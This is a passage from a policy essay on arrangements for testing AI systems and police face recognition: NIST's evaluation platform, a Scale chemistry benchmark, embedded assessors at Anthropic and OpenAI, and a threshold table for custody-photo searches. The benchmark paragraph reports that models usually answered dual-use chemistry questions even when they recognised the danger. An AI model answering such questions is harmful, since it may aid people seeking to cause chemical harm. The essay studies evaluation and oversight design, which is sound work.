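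The public would also learn nothing from secret reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that outsiders would have to take the word of the White House and the companies. The NSA could publish an unclassified summary with the number of models tested, the number in each of the three groups, and how often the director departed from the centre's finding. The last figure would be especially useful because it would reveal a pattern of disagreement without describing any method of attack. The summary would be hard to verify while the full reports stayed secret, so Congress or its auditors would need staff with security clearances to compare the two.

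The October memo's other proposal, which requires no secret information, is for NIST to publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get a powerful model before everyone else. This would cost about $2.5 million. A hospital or a small water company could then see whether it qualified and object if a better-connected rival with a weaker case was chosen.

### Test questions that a neutral body keeps

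Users often have the best test material, such as real camera footage or patients' records, but neither they nor the developer should control the final test. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that separates supplying the data from running the test. As NIST (2026) describes it, a "data provider" submits unpublished data and a task to perform on it, and a developer submits a model. NIST runs the test, so the developer never sees the test data and can't train the model on it. NIST then publishes the scores by name, along with the measure it used and the uncertainty.

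Under this arrangement, the user helps choose what to test but doesn't run the test or control the results. A police force could supply blurred pictures from street cameras without building a laboratory. But it could also leave out the kinds of pictures on which the software fails most often, which would distort the results just as a false declaration would in deVadoss's audits. To prevent this, NIST would need a random sample of the force's real searches, or data from several forces.

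The platform is still small, with three tests and results from one model at launch. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists public safety as one of the first three subjects. NIST will add only a few more tests in the first phase and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add, so police or hospital data that is hard to work with could wait a long time. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn that results on these tasks may not carry over to other data, and that a good score isn't an endorsement. NIST also doesn't set a passing score, so someone else has to decide what score is good enough.

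Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed a chemistry test with NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI, and published it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and the company supplied 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on questions it had kept from them, and the best got roughly 67 per cent right. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale's head of policy said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Under this arrangement, the government doesn't have to hire every expert itself, but it depends on a company with an interest in selling it more tests.

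### Assessors inside AI companies

The newest arrangement lets outside evaluators work inside an AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it in 2026 as part of a plan for "pacing the frontier", according to the Federation of American Scientists. In October, Anthropic admitted a six-person team from METR and compared its members to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

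OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set range of work. The four can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A hospital could admit assessors in the same way. They would notice things that never appear in a test report, such as a ward that has silenced the sepsis alarm because it rings too often. The hospital would still make every decision about the standard and would give up only some of its control over information. This makes the arrangement easy to agree to, but it is the weakest of these arrangements if nobody else has the power to act on what the assessors find.

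In its first report under the new arrangement, METR told the public that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. Outsiders could hardly have established this, although redactions kept readers from checking much of the evidence. Access can also make assessors dependent on the company that grants it. METR's work and reputation increasingly rely on seeing things that other evaluators can't, and an assessor who expects to lose that access after a harsh report may write a milder one without being asked. Bank examiners have less of this problem because they work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them. A law that guaranteed access for a fixed term would bring AI assessors closer to that position. Random repeat checks like Gujarat's could also help, with a second team sometimes examining the same evidence.

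### A face search, decision by decision

These arrangements apply to different parts of a standard, so a regulator can combine them. Suppose Britain creates the independent body that the Home Office has proposed for police use of face recognition, and it has to write a standard for searching custody photographs. It could divide the six decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
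| What to test | A committee on which the police have at most a third of the seats, with a random sample of real searches that the regulator draws | Officers know what street-camera pictures look like but could leave out the hardest ones |
| How to measure it | The regulator | An average would hide how often the software misidentifies Black women |
| Where the threshold lies | The regulator limits false matches for each group, and each force chooses a setting within the limit | Forces gain the extra leads while strangers bear most of the false matches |
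| Who runs the test | A laboratory that the regulator picks and pays from a levy on all forces | No force can reward a lenient laboratory |
| Who grants waivers | The regulator, except that a senior officer can approve a single urgent search and must report it the next day | A delay could cost a kidnapped child's life, but a permanent exception would undo the limit |
| Who sees the results | The public sees the threshold and the error rates, and only the regulator and the laboratory see the test pictures | Outsiders can check the decision, but developers can't train on the pictures |

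The regulator might allow at most 20 false matches per 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, whatever their sex or ethnic group. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the old software, a threshold of 0.80 would have failed, because it produced 99 false matches per 1,000 searches for Black women. A threshold of 0.85 would have passed with 12, but it would have missed 16 more suspects in every 1,000 who were in the database. A force that worried more about false matches could have chosen 0.90 and missed another 55.

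The figure of 20 reflects a judgement about how much suspicion innocent people should bear to help the police catch offenders. The police can help estimate how much harm a lost lead does, but their knowledge doesn't give them a better claim than anyone else to decide how much weight a false arrest should carry. Parliament, or a regulator that answers to it, should set the figure and explain its choice.

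The laboratory would have to test the whole process, including the officers who check the matches, because the officers in Alvi Choudhury's case approved the software's mistake. It would also need a database of realistic size. Both requirements make the test more expensive, but a shared levy would spread the cost over 43 forces, and one good test of the national system could serve them all.

Forces would probably complain about lost leads, as they did in 2024. They should be able to challenge the limit, but with better evidence than a count of leads. With the regulator's consent, a few forces could run each search at both the permitted threshold and a lower one for, say, three months. A separate team would check the extra matches against other evidence before any officer acted on them, and the laboratory would count how many were right. If most were, the regulator would have a good reason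 to relax the limit.
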